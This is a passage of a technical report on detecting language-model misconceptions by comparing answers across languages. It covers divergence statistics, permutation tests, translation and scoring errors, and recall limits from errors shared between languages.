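Entropy, the measure behind semantic entropy, can separate variation within each language from differences between them. The figures below are in *bits*, which means using log₂ instead of the natural logarithm. For two possible answers, entropy then ranges from 0, when all the answers agree, to 1, when they split evenly. If a researcher collects the same number of answers in two languages and pools them,

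entropy of pooled answers = average entropy within the languages + Jensen-Shannon divergence between them.

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* measures how different the two sets of answers are. It is 0 when each answer is equally common in both languages and 1 bit when the two sets have no answers in common. DeDeo, Hawkins and colleagues (2013) used it in *Bootstrap Methods for the Empirical Study of Decision-Making and Information Flows* to compare transcripts of trials that ended in guilty and not-guilty verdicts. They explain it as how much one observation reduces uncertainty about which group it came from. Here, it is how much one answer reveals about the language of the question.

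The table shows invented results for three questions, each asked ten times in Korean and ten times in English. Every answer either repeats a myth or is correct.

| Myth in Korean | Myth in English | Average entropy within languages | Divergence between languages | Entropy of pooled answers | Which check catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 0/10 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.99 | Cross-language |
| 5/10 | 2/10 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.93 | One-language |
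| 10/10 | 10/10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |

For the first question, 9 of the 20 pooled answers repeat the myth, which gives an entropy of 0.99 bits. The Korean answers have an entropy of 0.47 bits and the English answers 0, for an average of 0.23. Subtracting this average from the pooled entropy gives a divergence of 0.76 bits. A check of the Korean answers alone might miss the myth, because only one answer in ten disagrees with the rest, but comparing the two languages shows a clear conflict.

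The second question has nearly the same pooled entropy, but almost all of it comes from variation within the languages. Checking Korean alone would reveal this variation, since the Korean answers split evenly. Comparing one answer from each language would produce a disagreement half the time, but that would add little to the Korean check. In the third question, the languages share the same error, which doesn't show up in either measure.

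The divergence also depends on how strictly the judge model decides whether two answers match. If a model always gives the myth of the three-second goldfish memory in English and the seven-second version in Chinese, the divergence is 1 bit when the judge counts these as different answers and 0 when it counts them as the same.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar split using different models instead of different languages. It subtracts the variation within one model's answers from that model's total disagreement with five models. Among the 5% of answers on which the models were most self-consistent, wrong answers had significantly more disagreement between models than right ones. TruthfulQA was one of the ten tasks. So comparing languages could plausibly find consistent errors too,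 although models from different companies may differ more than one model's answers in two languages.

### How large a divergence chance can produce

Even if the underlying rates are equal, ten answers from each language will rarely contain the same number of myths, so the measured divergence is usually above zero. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (Karasan and Hekimoğlu, 2026) derives the approximate size of this chance divergence for use in monitoring credit risk models. For two possible answers and ten samples per language, the formula gives an average of about 0.04 bits when the rates are equal. Chance alone would produce a divergence above about 0.14 bits only 5% of the time. The 0.07 in the second row is therefore within the range of chance, while the 0.76 in the first is far outside it.

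For samples this small, the formula is unreliable and Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend a *permutation test*. For each question, a program pools the twenty answers, randomly assigns ten to each language, and recalculates the divergence. It repeats this many times and counts how often the result is at least as large as the original divergence. This happens in 35% of shuffles for 5/10 against 2/10, and in about one in 8,400 for 9/10 against 0/10.

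The two methods can disagree. If a model repeats the myth in 10 of 10 answers in one language and 6 of 10 in another, the divergence is 0.24 bits. That is well above the 0.14 cutoff, but 9% of shuffles produce a difference that large. With 20 of 20 and 12 of 20, the divergence is the same, but only 0.3% of shuffles match it. The languages then almost certainly differ, but the myth is still the most frequent answer in both. A stable difference therefore requires both a divergence too large to be explained by chance and a different top answer in each language.

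Chance also matters more when there are many comparisons. Testing 1,000 questions at the 5% level could produce up to 50 flags by chance. If 5% of the questions had stable differences, there could be as many chance flags as stable differences. Adding languages has a similar effect. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a paper on automated safety systems, notes that sampling noise alone creates a gap between the best- and worst-served languages, which grows with the number of languages compared. Anyone who tests eight languages and reports the most divergent pair should also select the most divergent pair in every shuffle.

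Small samples also bias the entropy estimates. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that the usual estimate of semantic entropy from ten answers is too low on average, partly because ten answers can miss the rarer ones. The entropy of twenty pooled answers is underestimated by less, so the estimated divergence tends to be too high. DeDeo and colleagues correct for this by resampling the observed answers with replacement, averaging the resulting divergences, and subtracting that average from twice the original estimate.

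### How much the wording changes within one language

Repeated sampling doesn't remove the effect of the translator's word choice. If one Basque synonym reliably leads a model to repeat a myth, ten answers to the same Basque question may all repeat it. This would look like a stable difference between Basque and English, but it could disappear with another translation.

About 100 answers, 12% of the set, changed label between the professional and machine translations of TruthfulQA, but the average scores barely differed. Calvo Figueras and colleagues inspected these answers and found no pattern. Often a synonym was enough to produce a false answer, and this happened about equally in both directions, so the changes cancelled out in the average.

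This 12% is a *noise floor*, the amount of disagreement to expect without any change of language. The larger Gemma model's 11-point drop from English to Basque amounts to about 89 questions, and labels differed on about as many questions between two translations into the same language. The drop in the average is still meaningful because those 89 questions are a net loss, while the changes between translations mostly cancel out. But a list of the individual questions on which English and Basque disagreed would probably include many whose labels would change with a different Basque wording.

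Some of the 100 changes may be mistakes by the judge model, and others may be random variation in the answers. The noise floor combines these with the effect of wording, so it is suitable for comparison with a simple cross-language check, which has all three problems. It is too high a standard for a check that uses many answers and several wordings. Each new set of questions therefore needs its own noise floor, which a researcher can measure by applying the full check to two independent translations into the same language.

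### How many answers and wordings to collect

The table shows how large a difference has to be to pass a permutation test at the 5% level, assuming the answers are independent. Each percentage is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least that large.

| Answers per language | Passes | Does not pass |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Nothing | 3/3 against 0/3 (10%) |
| 5 | 4/5 against 0/5 (4.8%) | 4/5 against 1/5 (21%) |
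| 10 | 8/10 against 2/10 (2.3%) | 8/10 against 3/10 (7.0%) |
| 20 | 14/20 against 6/20 (2.6%) | 14/20 against 7/20 (5.6%) |

Three answers per language are never enough to tell a stable difference from random variation. Five are enough to detect a nearly complete reversal between languages. Ten are a reasonable start, but if none of ten English answers repeats the myth, the true rate in English could still be as high as 26%.

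Large differences take few samples to detect. *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many answers are enough to tell which of two known distributions they came from. For an error rate of at most 5%, about 6 answers are enough when the divergence is 0.76 bits, and about 60 when it is 0.07 bits. A real check needs more, because nobody knows the two distributions in advance. But the differences that require the most sampling are also the least useful. In the 5/10 against 2/10 example, the Korean answers already vary enough for a one-language check to flag them.

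The ten answers should come from more than one wording of the question. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that the number of distinct answers rose with each additional paraphrase, up to the five tested. Using five wordings in each language and collecting two answers to each would still give ten answers per language. At least some of the wordings should come from separate translations, since rewordings of one bad translation may keep its mistake.

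Answers to the same wording tend to resemble each other, so the permutation test should shuffle whole wordings rather than single answers. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recommends this for any test whose cases come in clusters. With five wordings per language, there are 252 ways to divide them, and a complete reversal has a p-value of 0.8%. With three, the lowest possible p-value is 10%, so the test needs at least four wordings per language.

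If the result is close to the threshold, more sampling may settle it. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes adding answers until the entropy estimate is good enough, so easy questions need fewer answers. In tests of unsafe responses, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates stabilized after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. But a researcher who keeps adding answers until the difference looks significant will eventually find some differences by chance, so the final test should use a fresh set of answers.

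## Ruling out differences that do not show a false belief

A disagreement that persists across repeated samples may still not come from a misconception. The two versions of the question may mean different things, or each answer may be right in a different country. The model may answer "true" more readily in one language, or the scoring may be less accurate for one of the languages. More sampling won't reveal these causes, because they affect every sample in much the same way.

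### The translation asks something else

Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, traced a large gap in models' scores between languages mostly to the test. They used MGSM, a set of 250 school arithmetic problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. GPT-5 solved 97.6% of the problems in English but only 80.0% in French, well below its 95.2% in Swahili. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did worst in French. Since French is far more common in training text than Swahili, the test was a more likely cause of the low French scores than the models were.

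Some translations changed the problem. In one English problem, a glass costs $5 but "every second glass" costs 60% of the price. In the German version, each additional glass costs 60% of the price. Ten glasses would cost $40 in English and $32 in German, so a model that solved both versions correctly would appear to contradict itself. Another German version asks how many girls are in the scouts, while the English asks how many are not.

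Whenever most of the strong models failed a translated problem, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again, repeating this until models could solve it. They also reworded 22 faulty or ambiguous English problems and fixed the program that read the final number, which had misread French formats such as 2.000 for two thousand. After these repairs, GPT-5's gap between English and French fell from 17.6 points to 1.2, or three problems out of 250. Fixing the program alone raised its French score by 10 points, and the corrected problems added another 8.4. Some weaker models still had sizeable gaps. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored 97.2% in English and 85.2% in Swahili.

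Repairing translations this way would be a mistake when testing for misconceptions. If a model repeated the fan myth in Korean, researchers would keep retranslating the question until the myth disappeared, perhaps because the new wording hinted at the answer. A bilingual reader who hasn't seen the model's answers should decide whether the two versions match. Retranslating only when models fail can also miss translation errors that don't stop them from solving the problem. One German version had "Thursday" for "Tuesday", but most models still solved it, and the researchers found the error only by reading the problem.

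*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) examines machine translations of five test sets, including TruthfulQA. Accuracy was about 6 to 8 points lower on questions with translation errors, or 6 to 11 points lower when counting only questions the model had solved in English. In one French question, "Wrong" had become "Faux", which turned a moral judgment into a factual one. Software can't yet reliably find such errors. GPT-5.2, the best of five automatic checkers, found only 44% of the passages that professional translators had marked as faulty.

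*Recovered in Translation* (2026) points out that translating a multiple-choice question separately from its options can also cause grammatical gender to give away the right option.

A useful test for a single flagged question is to translate the foreign version literally back into English and ask the model the translated question. If its answer to the glass problem changes from $40 to $32, the wording explains the disagreement. If the answer stays the same, the wording is a less likely cause, although the back-translation may have lost the difference in wording.

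### The model says "true" more readily in one language

In many tests, a model labels a statement true or false, and it can favour one label regardless of the statement. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from Wikidata and made false versions of them, for example by replacing the subject with a random one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote each fact and each false version as a sentence in eight languages, and five models judged the sentences.

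The table shows the percentage of true statements that each of three models accepted and the percentage of random-subject falsehoods it rejected. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two. A model that always answers "true" scores 50%.

| Model | Language | True statements accepted | False statements rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 80.1 | 69.5 | 74.8 |
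| Llama 3.1 8B | Korean | 88.4 | 24.8 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | English | 58.0 | 64.1 | 61.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Korean | 21.6 | 77.4 | 49.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | English | 75.4 | 81.0 | 78.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Korean | 67.2 | 78.4 | 72.8 |

Llama calls statements true more readily in Korean than in English. If half the statements were true and half false, it would call about 82% of them true in Korean and 55% in English. It scores higher in Korean on true statements alone, but its balanced accuracy is lower, which shows that it is worse at telling true from false in Korean. So if Llama labels the fan myth true in Korean and false in English, that is weak evidence that it learned anything about fans from Korean text.

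Qwen3-14B leans the other way in Korean, towards "false". It rejects most Korean statements, true or false, so the check could miss a Korean myth. It also often answered "unsure", which counts as wrong here. Gemini shows little lean, but it wrote the sentences, which may have given it an advantage. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean, and all the models were given instructions in English, so these figures may not apply to another model or prompt. Anyone using the check has to measure the lean for each model.

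The simplest control is to ask about both the claim and its negation.

| "A fan left on overnight can kill you" | "A fan left on overnight cannot kill you" | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| True | False | The model asserts the myth |
| False | True | The model rejects the myth |
| True | True | It leans towards "true" |
| False | False | It leans towards "false" |

The fan myth counts as language-confined only if the Korean answers fit the first row and the English answers fit the second. Having the model label statements is safer than asking it negative questions. Korean speakers who agree that a fan can't kill you usually answer "Can't a fan kill you?" with "yes", whereas English speakers would say "no".

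Yes-or-no questions can create a difference between languages. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models passages from legal documents and compared their answers to neutral questions, such as whether a clause was valid or void, with their answers to yes-or-no versions. In English, the yes-or-no wording increased the number of negative answers by 31% to 203%, depending on the model. Four of the five models also tended to answer "no" when asked whether they disagreed, even though "no" then meant agreement. German and Polish showed no clear pattern. The same wording could therefore make a model reject a myth in English but not in German. A neutral question, such as whether a fan left on overnight is dangerous or harmless, avoids this, especially if the researcher reverses the order of the options half the time.

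A verdict can also be wrong even though the model has the information it needs. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 1,500 claims in eight languages. They used AUROC to measure how well each model's preference for "true" separated true claims from false ones, a measure that a constant lean towards "true" doesn't affect. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.857 in English but 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to chance. Yet a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.871 in Arabic.

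The model's internal states thus distinguished true Arabic claims from false ones, but its answers did not. A wrong answer of this kind is still a problem for users, but it is poor evidence that the model absorbed a falsehood from Arabic text. A researcher who cannot inspect the internal states can at least check whether the model tells ordinary true and false statements apart in that language.

### The right answer depends on the place

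The right number to dial for an ambulance depends on the country. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) built a test set, LocQA, from 44 questions whose answers vary in this way, including questions about the legal drinking age, the national currency and the date of the constitution. They had the questions translated to give versions in 12 languages and collected answers for 49 combinations of language and country. No question names a place, so a model's answer shows which country it has assumed.

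Across 32 models, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses to questions in languages other than English. Coincidence would account for 26 percentage points of this, because some countries share the American answer (Indonesia's drinking age is also 21, for example). The excess averaged 24 points and ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 42 for Grok 4. Models unnecessarily added the American answer to a correct local one in 17.5% of responses and replaced the local answer with it in 6.5%. Asked in French when the constitution was signed, one model gave the US date, 17 September 1787.

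These questions can cause false alarms, as with the ambulance number, but they can also hide errors. If a model gives the date of the American constitution in both English and French, the answers agree, and the check passes an answer that is wrong for most French speakers. The right answer can also vary by country within one language. In Spanish, 911 is right for Mexico but wrong for Spain. The models tended to give the answers for countries with larger populations.

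One control is to name the same place in both versions of the question and ask again. If the disagreement disappears, the model had probably assumed different countries. However, a model can still answer for the wrong country after the place is named. When Mor-Lan and colleagues named the place, the more accurate models made fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors were American answers.

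Another control is to keep the user's identity the same while changing the language, as *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* does. A researcher might tell the model in both Korean and English that the user lives in Canada. If its answers still differ, the user's assumed home is unlikely to be the reason. Kim and Lee found that mentioning Korea can itself prompt a model to bring up Korean superstitions, so a neutral country is a better choice for testing the fan myth.

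One can also excuse too many disagreements as local differences. For *XLQA* (2025), Roh, Ju and Lee took 3,000 questions from existing English sets and had GPT-4.1 translate them and search the web for an answer suited to each language. One question asks how long the Twin Towers took to build. The English answer is about the World Trade Center and the Korean one is about the LG Twin Towers in South Korea, so both can be right.

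Roh and colleagues classed 2,356 of the questions as sensitive to place because the answer in at least one language conflicted with the English one. Annotators reviewed the conflicts, but the published examples include who won *America's Got Talent* in 2015, which has the same answer everywhere. A conflict over that question is more likely an error than a real difference between places. A reviewer should therefore read each question and decide whether its answer depends on place before seeing whether the answers disagree.

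### The scoring treats languages differently

Scoring can make a model's equivalent answers in two languages look different. In the arithmetic study, one scoring program couldn't read Bengali numerals. Fixing how it read numbers, without changing any problems, raised Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali from 45.2% to 86.4%.

A subtler problem is that judge models can be less reliable in some languages than in others. For the multilingual TruthfulQA, Calvo Figueras and colleagues trained several judges and compared their verdicts with human ones. The best judge had a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.74 in English, between 0.70 and 0.75 in Spanish, Catalan and Galician, and 0.60 in Basque. An older judge trained only on English data scored 0.71 in English but only 0.20 in Basque.

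If the best judge errs equally often in both directions, these values mean that it disagrees with people on roughly one answer in eight in English and one in five in Basque. If its errors in the two languages are independent, its verdicts will differ on more than a quarter of the questions even if a model gives equivalent answers in both. The real figure is probably lower, since the judge may err on the same questions in both languages, but a list of apparent Basque myths could still contain many of the judge's mistakes.

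A researcher can test a judge with little effort on answers already known to be true or false. Fu and Liu gave their judges only correct reference answers, so every rejection was a mistake. On arithmetic problems, the five judges accepted between 56% and 85% of the answers. TruthfulQA also has false reference answers, so a similar test could show whether a judge is too lenient in one language. Researchers should report the results separately for each language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* describes an evaluation with a correlation of 0.948 between judge and expert grades, but this figure combines two languages and could hide a weakness in one of them.

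Another option is to translate all the answers into English before comparing them, as *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) does. This avoids relying on the judge's Basque, but the translation may hide a real difference, so the original answers should be kept.

Evasive answers can reverse a comparison between languages because TruthfulQA counts them as truthful. The base models gave them much more often in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English or Basque, possibly because they were copying the prompt, which included "I have no comment" as a sample answer to a nonsensical question. The base version of Llama 3 70B scored 44.2% for truthfulness in English and 64.1% in Galician, but only 75.0% of its Galician answers were informative, compared with 95.8% in English. If every uninformative answer counted as truthful, about 40% of its English answers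 and 39% of its Galician answers were both truthful and informative, which removes Galician's 20-point advantage.

It is better to record whether each answer asserts the myth, rejects it or does neither, and to report all three, than to count evasions as wrong. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* marks a refusal to answer an answerable question as incorrect, which would penalise whichever language has more refusals. In LocQA, the share of responses with no usable answer ranged from 11.3% in English to 27.8% in Hebrew.

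### Examining a flagged answer

The steps below start with the quickest. A researcher can stop once one of them explains the disagreement.

1. **Read both answers in full.** Check that they really contradict each other and that neither is evasive. Look for misread numbers and mistakes by the judge model.
2. **Repeat the question in both languages**, using several wordings, to rule out random variation.
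3. **Decide whether the question depends on a place or date.** If it does, add the same place and date to both versions and ask again.
4. **Compare the two versions of the question.** Ask a bilingual reader who hasn't seen the answers whether they mean the same thing. Then put a literal back-translation to the model.
5. **Ask about the claim and its negation** in both languages, or use a neutral question with the options in both orders.
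6. **Test the model on ordinary true and false statements** in both languages. If it does little better than chance in one of them, don't treat its answer in that language as evidence of a myth.
7. **Label what you find.** *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) sorts conflicting answers into contradictions, cultural discrepancies and cases with too little information. For this check, add labels for translation and scoring errors.
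8. **Examine some unflagged questions in the same way.** A mistranslation can hide a disagreement as well as create one. Removing faulty questions only when they cause false alarms would make the check look more precise than it is, much as choosing questions that a model fails in English does.

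## Whether the check catches errors that one-language checks miss

Once a researcher has ruled out noise, mistranslation and local differences, some of the remaining disagreements between languages will come from real errors. But repeating or rewording the question in English might have found many of these errors with less work, so translating it is worthwhile only if it catches errors that those checks miss.

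### The test on TruthfulQA

The most direct evidence comes from Ding and colleagues, who tested their Rowen system on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2024. Rowen flags an answer when the model's English and Chinese replies disagree too often, then searches the web and rewrites the answer. They also tried triggering the search with other checks, including SelfCheckGPT, SAC3 and LUQ (another one-language check based on repeated sampling). The table gives the results on TruthfulQA. The researchers reported search rates for only some of the methods.

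| What triggers a search | Questions searched | Truthful final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-3.5 Turbo alone) | 0% | 47.9% |
| SelfCheckGPT, best version | 51.3% | 53.1% |
| SAC3 | 20.8% | 52.2% |
| LUQ | – | 55.1% |
| Second model, English only | – | 56.3% |
| Cross-language check, English and Chinese | – | 57.4% |
| Cross-language check and second model | 23.0% | 59.3% |

The cross-language check beat SAC3 by 5.2 points but LUQ by only 2.3. If the test used all 817 questions, a 2.3-point lead is about 19 answers. Two independent scores on that many questions could differ by nearly five points by chance, although using the same questions for both methods usually narrows that margin. The lead over SAC3 disappears when the second language is French or German instead of Chinese.

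The combined method scored 7.7% higher than LUQ in relative terms. Ding and colleagues report a relative improvement of 16.74% over what they call the strongest existing method, in which several copies of the model debate the answer. That method scored 50.8%, which is lower than LUQ's score.

Asking a second model, Qwen-Max, in English worked almost as well as asking the original model in Chinese. The score fell to 54.1% and 52.5% when two weaker Qwen models replaced Qwen-Max, so the result depends heavily on how good the second model is. The cross-language check scored 55.3% when applied to the original question alone, without rewordings, so rewording accounted for about 2 of the 9.5 points gained over GPT-3.5 Turbo.

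### What the scores say about detection

All these scores measure detection and repair together. Flagging an answer changes the score only if the search then fixes a wrong answer or spoils a correct one. Searching can make answers much worse. Factool, which averaged 12.5 searches per question, scored 34.5%, far below GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. A check can therefore score well partly by leaving correct answers alone. Rowen also starts by prompting the model to examine the question's assumptions, which may improve its answers before any check.

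The share of questions searched allows a somewhat fairer comparison. The combined method searched for 23.0% of the questions and gained 11.4 points, while SAC3 searched for 20.8% and gained 4.3. If the repair step worked equally well for both, the combined method must have been better at selecting which questions to search. However, Ding and colleagues tuned the combined method on TruthfulQA, and it uses a second model as well as a second language, so the result doesn't show how much checking in Chinese contributed.

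They report one measure of detection, again only for the combined method. Its detection accuracy, presumably the share of answers it correctly classified as right or wrong, was 59.0% on TruthfulQA and 73.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong on 52.1% of TruthfulQA, so flagging every answer as wrong would be 52.1% accurate. It was right on 61.4% of StrategyQA, so flagging no answers would be 61.4% accurate. The method beat these simple rules by about 7 percentage points on misconceptions and 12 on reasoning questions.

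The paper doesn't give recall or precision, but the other figures imply rough values. Take 1,000 TruthfulQA answers, of which 479 are right and 521 wrong. The method flags 230 of them. If *x* of the flagged answers are wrong, it has flagged 230 − *x* right answers and left 249 + *x* right answers alone. It classifies 590 answers correctly, so

*x* + (249 + *x*) = 590,

which gives *x* ≈ 170. Recall is then about 33% (170 of 521) and precision about 74% (170 of 230). The same calculation for StrategyQA gives a recall of 41% and a precision of 79%.

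This assumes the first answers were as truthful as GPT-3.5 Turbo's usual ones. If between 45% and 55% of them were truthful, recall would still be 30% to 34%, but precision could be from 59% to 80%. So even with a second model's help, the method probably missed about two thirds of the errors on TruthfulQA. It is unknown how many of the errors it caught would also have shown up in repeated English answers.

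### How shared errors limit recall

A cross-language check can flag a shared error only through a mistake in comparing the answers. Suppose a model gives W wrong answers in the language a user wants to check, and in S of those cases it gives the same wrong answer in the second language. The check can catch at most W − S errors, so

recall ≤ (W − S) / W = 1 − S/W.

If 60% of the errors are the same in both languages, recall can't exceed 40%, no matter how many times the researcher samples answers or rewords the questions. Adding a third language raises this limit only if the model answers some of the questions behind those shared errors differently in that language. Recall will usually be below the limit, because a rule like Rowen's doesn't count a disagreement that appears in only one or two of the six pairs.

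True-or-false questions are easier to score, but if the model gets one wrong in both languages, the two answers are always the same and the check can't catch the error. Wrong answers to an open question can differ. For example, the model might say in one language that goldfish have a three-second memory and in the other that they have a seven-second memory.

A test from September 2026 gives some idea of how common shared errors are, though it did not cover misconceptions. In *FIRMCORE*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 2,805 pairs of company profiles in Chinese and English. For each pair, the model had to say whether the companies had an opportunity to work together and, if so, its strength, its type and which company would supply the other. The correct answer was the same in both languages, and an answer counted as right only if every part was right.

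Shared errors are pairs on which a model gave the same wrong answer in both languages. Their share is the percentage of pairs with identical answers minus the percentage that the model got right in both languages. Across the 17 models, it ranged from 6.3% for Llama 3.2 3B to 38.8% for Gemma 3 12B. The eight models that the researchers accessed through online services were mostly larger and more recent, and their shares ranged from 21.5% to 36.9%.

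The published figures are also enough to calculate how a simple cross-language check would have performed. In the table below, the user checks the Chinese answer by flagging it whenever the English answer differs.

| Model | Chinese answers wrong | Same wrong answer in English | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 38.4% | 21.5% | 44% | 75% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 42.4% | 25.0% | 41% | 85% |
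| Kimi K2.7 | 58.5% | 26.1% | 55% | 85% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 28.4% | 55% | 89% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1% | 6.3% | 93% | 96% |

Llama 3.2 3B has by far the best figures because it was wrong on nearly every pair. Almost any flag would have been correct, and its wrong answers in the two languages rarely matched. The two most accurate models in the table have the lowest recall. Across the eight hosted models, 37% to 60% of the Chinese errors recurred identically in English, which limits recall to 40% to 63%.

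The result also depends on which language's answers the user checks. Qwen3.6-Max was more accurate in English, so checking its English answers against the Chinese ones gives a recall of only 34% and a precision of 63%.

These figures may not apply to myths. The models' most common mistake was to see an opportunity for any two companies in related businesses, and a model can have that habit in both languages without any false belief about the world. Du and colleagues also collected only one answer per language, so a one-language check might have caught some of the same errors.

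### Why wrong answers match

A model can be about equally accurate in two languages and still make different errors in each. *Polish-English medical knowledge transfer* (Grzybowski, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2024) tested models on Polish medical licensing exams and the examination centre's English translations. GPT-4o got 90.0% of the questions right in Polish and 88.7% in English. With those scores, the wrong answers might not overlap at all, or GPT-4o might have missed in English every question it missed in Polish.

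A gap in accuracy between two languages is more informative, because it guarantees that some of the model's answers disagree. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51.3% in Polish and 64.7% in English, so it must have got at least 13.4% of the questions wrong in Polish but right in English. Comparing its answers in the two languages would expose at least 28% of its Polish errors. For the larger Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 80.9% and 82.6%, that minimum is only 9%. Better models in this study had smaller gaps, so it is harder to tell from their scores whether checking a second language would help.

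Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, gave the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo simple factual questions, such as where a company has its headquarters, and four standard tests of language understanding. They compared its answers to the original English questions with its answers to English rewordings and to translations into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. Answers to the rewordings and translations agreed with the original answer less often when the original was wrong than when it was right. Asking the identical question twice produced a smaller difference in agreement between right and wrong answers, so random variation was only part of the reason. Some wrong answers still matched across languages.

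They argue that a matching wrong answer is good evidence that the model draws on the same knowledge in both languages, because the training text in two languages is unlikely to contain the same mistake. This is reasonable for a company's headquarters but much less so for a popular misconception, which may be common in both languages. A model could learn the goldfish myth separately from English and German text. Myths may therefore have a higher rate of shared errors than the facts in this study, even if the model keeps its knowledge in the two languages quite separate.

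Ohmer and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo questions in English about Olympic downhill medals. It gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when they repeated the question exactly, but only 61.5% of the time when they reworded it in English. A study that compared translation only with exact repetition could therefore attribute disagreements to the second language that rewording in English would also produce.

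### Whether the model is unsure in every language

If a model is unsure about the same questions in every language, checking its answers in a second language will mostly repeat the warnings from the first. *Shared Doubt* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on this from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal states, whether its French answers were right, then used it on other languages without retraining it.

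On a set of everyday factual questions, the classifier for Qwen3 8B scored an AUROC of 0.82 in both French and Spanish, 0.80 in Russian, 0.73 in Polish, 0.70 in English and 0.64 in Japanese. A classifier trained on Japanese scored 0.23 higher in Japanese than the one trained on French. The internal signs of a wrong answer are therefore similar in some languages but not identical in all.

This doesn't show that Qwen3 is uncertain about the same questions in every language. The French classifier could work in Spanish even if those questions were entirely different, as long as the uncertainty took the same form. To find out, a researcher could compare each question's classifier scores in the two languages. If the scores rose and fell together across questions, checking a second language would help little in detecting ordinary errors.

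In the same tests, a one-language signal, the probability that Qwen3 assigned to its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.81 in Spanish, 0.79 in Russian and 0.81 in Japanese. Using this signal requires access to the model's probabilities, but not a second language or any extra answers. A cross-language check would be worth the extra work only if it found errors that the model makes with high probability. Popular misconceptions are a plausible source of such errors, but neither *Shared Doubt* nor the other studies of shared errors described here tested them.

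### The same number of answers in one language or many

Rowen generates many answers to each question, so a fair comparison must give the one-language check the same number. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* makes this comparison for Wikidata facts, with 13 answers in the language of the question against one in each of 13 languages. The models range from GPT-4o (2024) to Grok 4.1 Fast (2025). The majority answer was right 72.3% of the time with 13 languages and 61.2% with one. Using many languages was also more accurate for the same amount of text processed.

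The benefit depended heavily on the language of the question. The table shows the percentage of questions with a correct answer.

| Language of question | A single answer | At least one of 13, same language | At least one of 13, in 13 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.6 | 84.0 | 87.2 |
| Chinese | 53.4 | 63.6 | 80.1 |
| All 13 languages | 62.1 | 76.1 | 86.3 |

These figures give a rough idea of how often another answer would contradict a wrong one. A single English answer was wrong 27.4% of the time. Repeating the question in English produced a right answer for about 42% of those errors, and asking in 13 languages did so for about 53%. For Chinese questions, repeating the question in Chinese produced a right answer for about 22% of errors, and asking in 13 languages did so for about 57%. On facts like these, someone who asks in English gains much less from other languages than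 someone who asks in Chinese.

The comparison measures how often the right answer appears, not how often the check raises false alarms. It also uses facts rather than myths, so the missing answer is usually one the model has difficulty recalling in English. With an English-language myth, however, the model may easily recall the popular answer in English and perhaps in several of the other 12 languages.

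### Counting only the additional errors

In a hypothetical example, a model gives 1,000 English answers, of which 200 are wrong. It repeats 60% of the wrong answers in the second language, and the check flags 10% of the right answers by mistake. If the check flags every error the model doesn't repeat, it catches 80 errors and raises 80 false alarms, so its recall is 40% and its precision is 50%.

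Suppose a one-language check on the same answers catches 70 errors and raises 40 false alarms, some of them on the same answers.

| Flagged by | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 50 | 20 |
| One-language check only | 20 | 20 |
| Cross-language check only | 30 | 60 |
| Neither | 100 | 700 |

The one-language check alone has a recall of 35% and a precision of 64%. Adding the cross-language check raises recall to 50% but lowers precision to 50%. The user has to look at 90 more answers to find 30 more errors, so a third of the additional answers are wrong. This is still better than picking at random from the answers the one-language check left unflagged, of which only 15% are wrong.

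Instead of translating, the user could lower the threshold of the one-language check until it flagged 90 more answers. If that found more than 30 errors, the second language would not have been worth adding. This seems quite possible for obscure facts, because Piratla and colleagues estimated that only 5% to 10% of the items in their datasets have a stable difference between languages. Most disagreements between languages would then come from answers that also vary in English.

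Lowering the threshold doesn't help detect a myth that the model repeats every time, because the myth gets the same score as a correct answer repeated just as consistently. If many of the 30 additional errors were such myths, the cross-language check would be catching errors that more English sampling couldn't.

### An experiment that would decide the question

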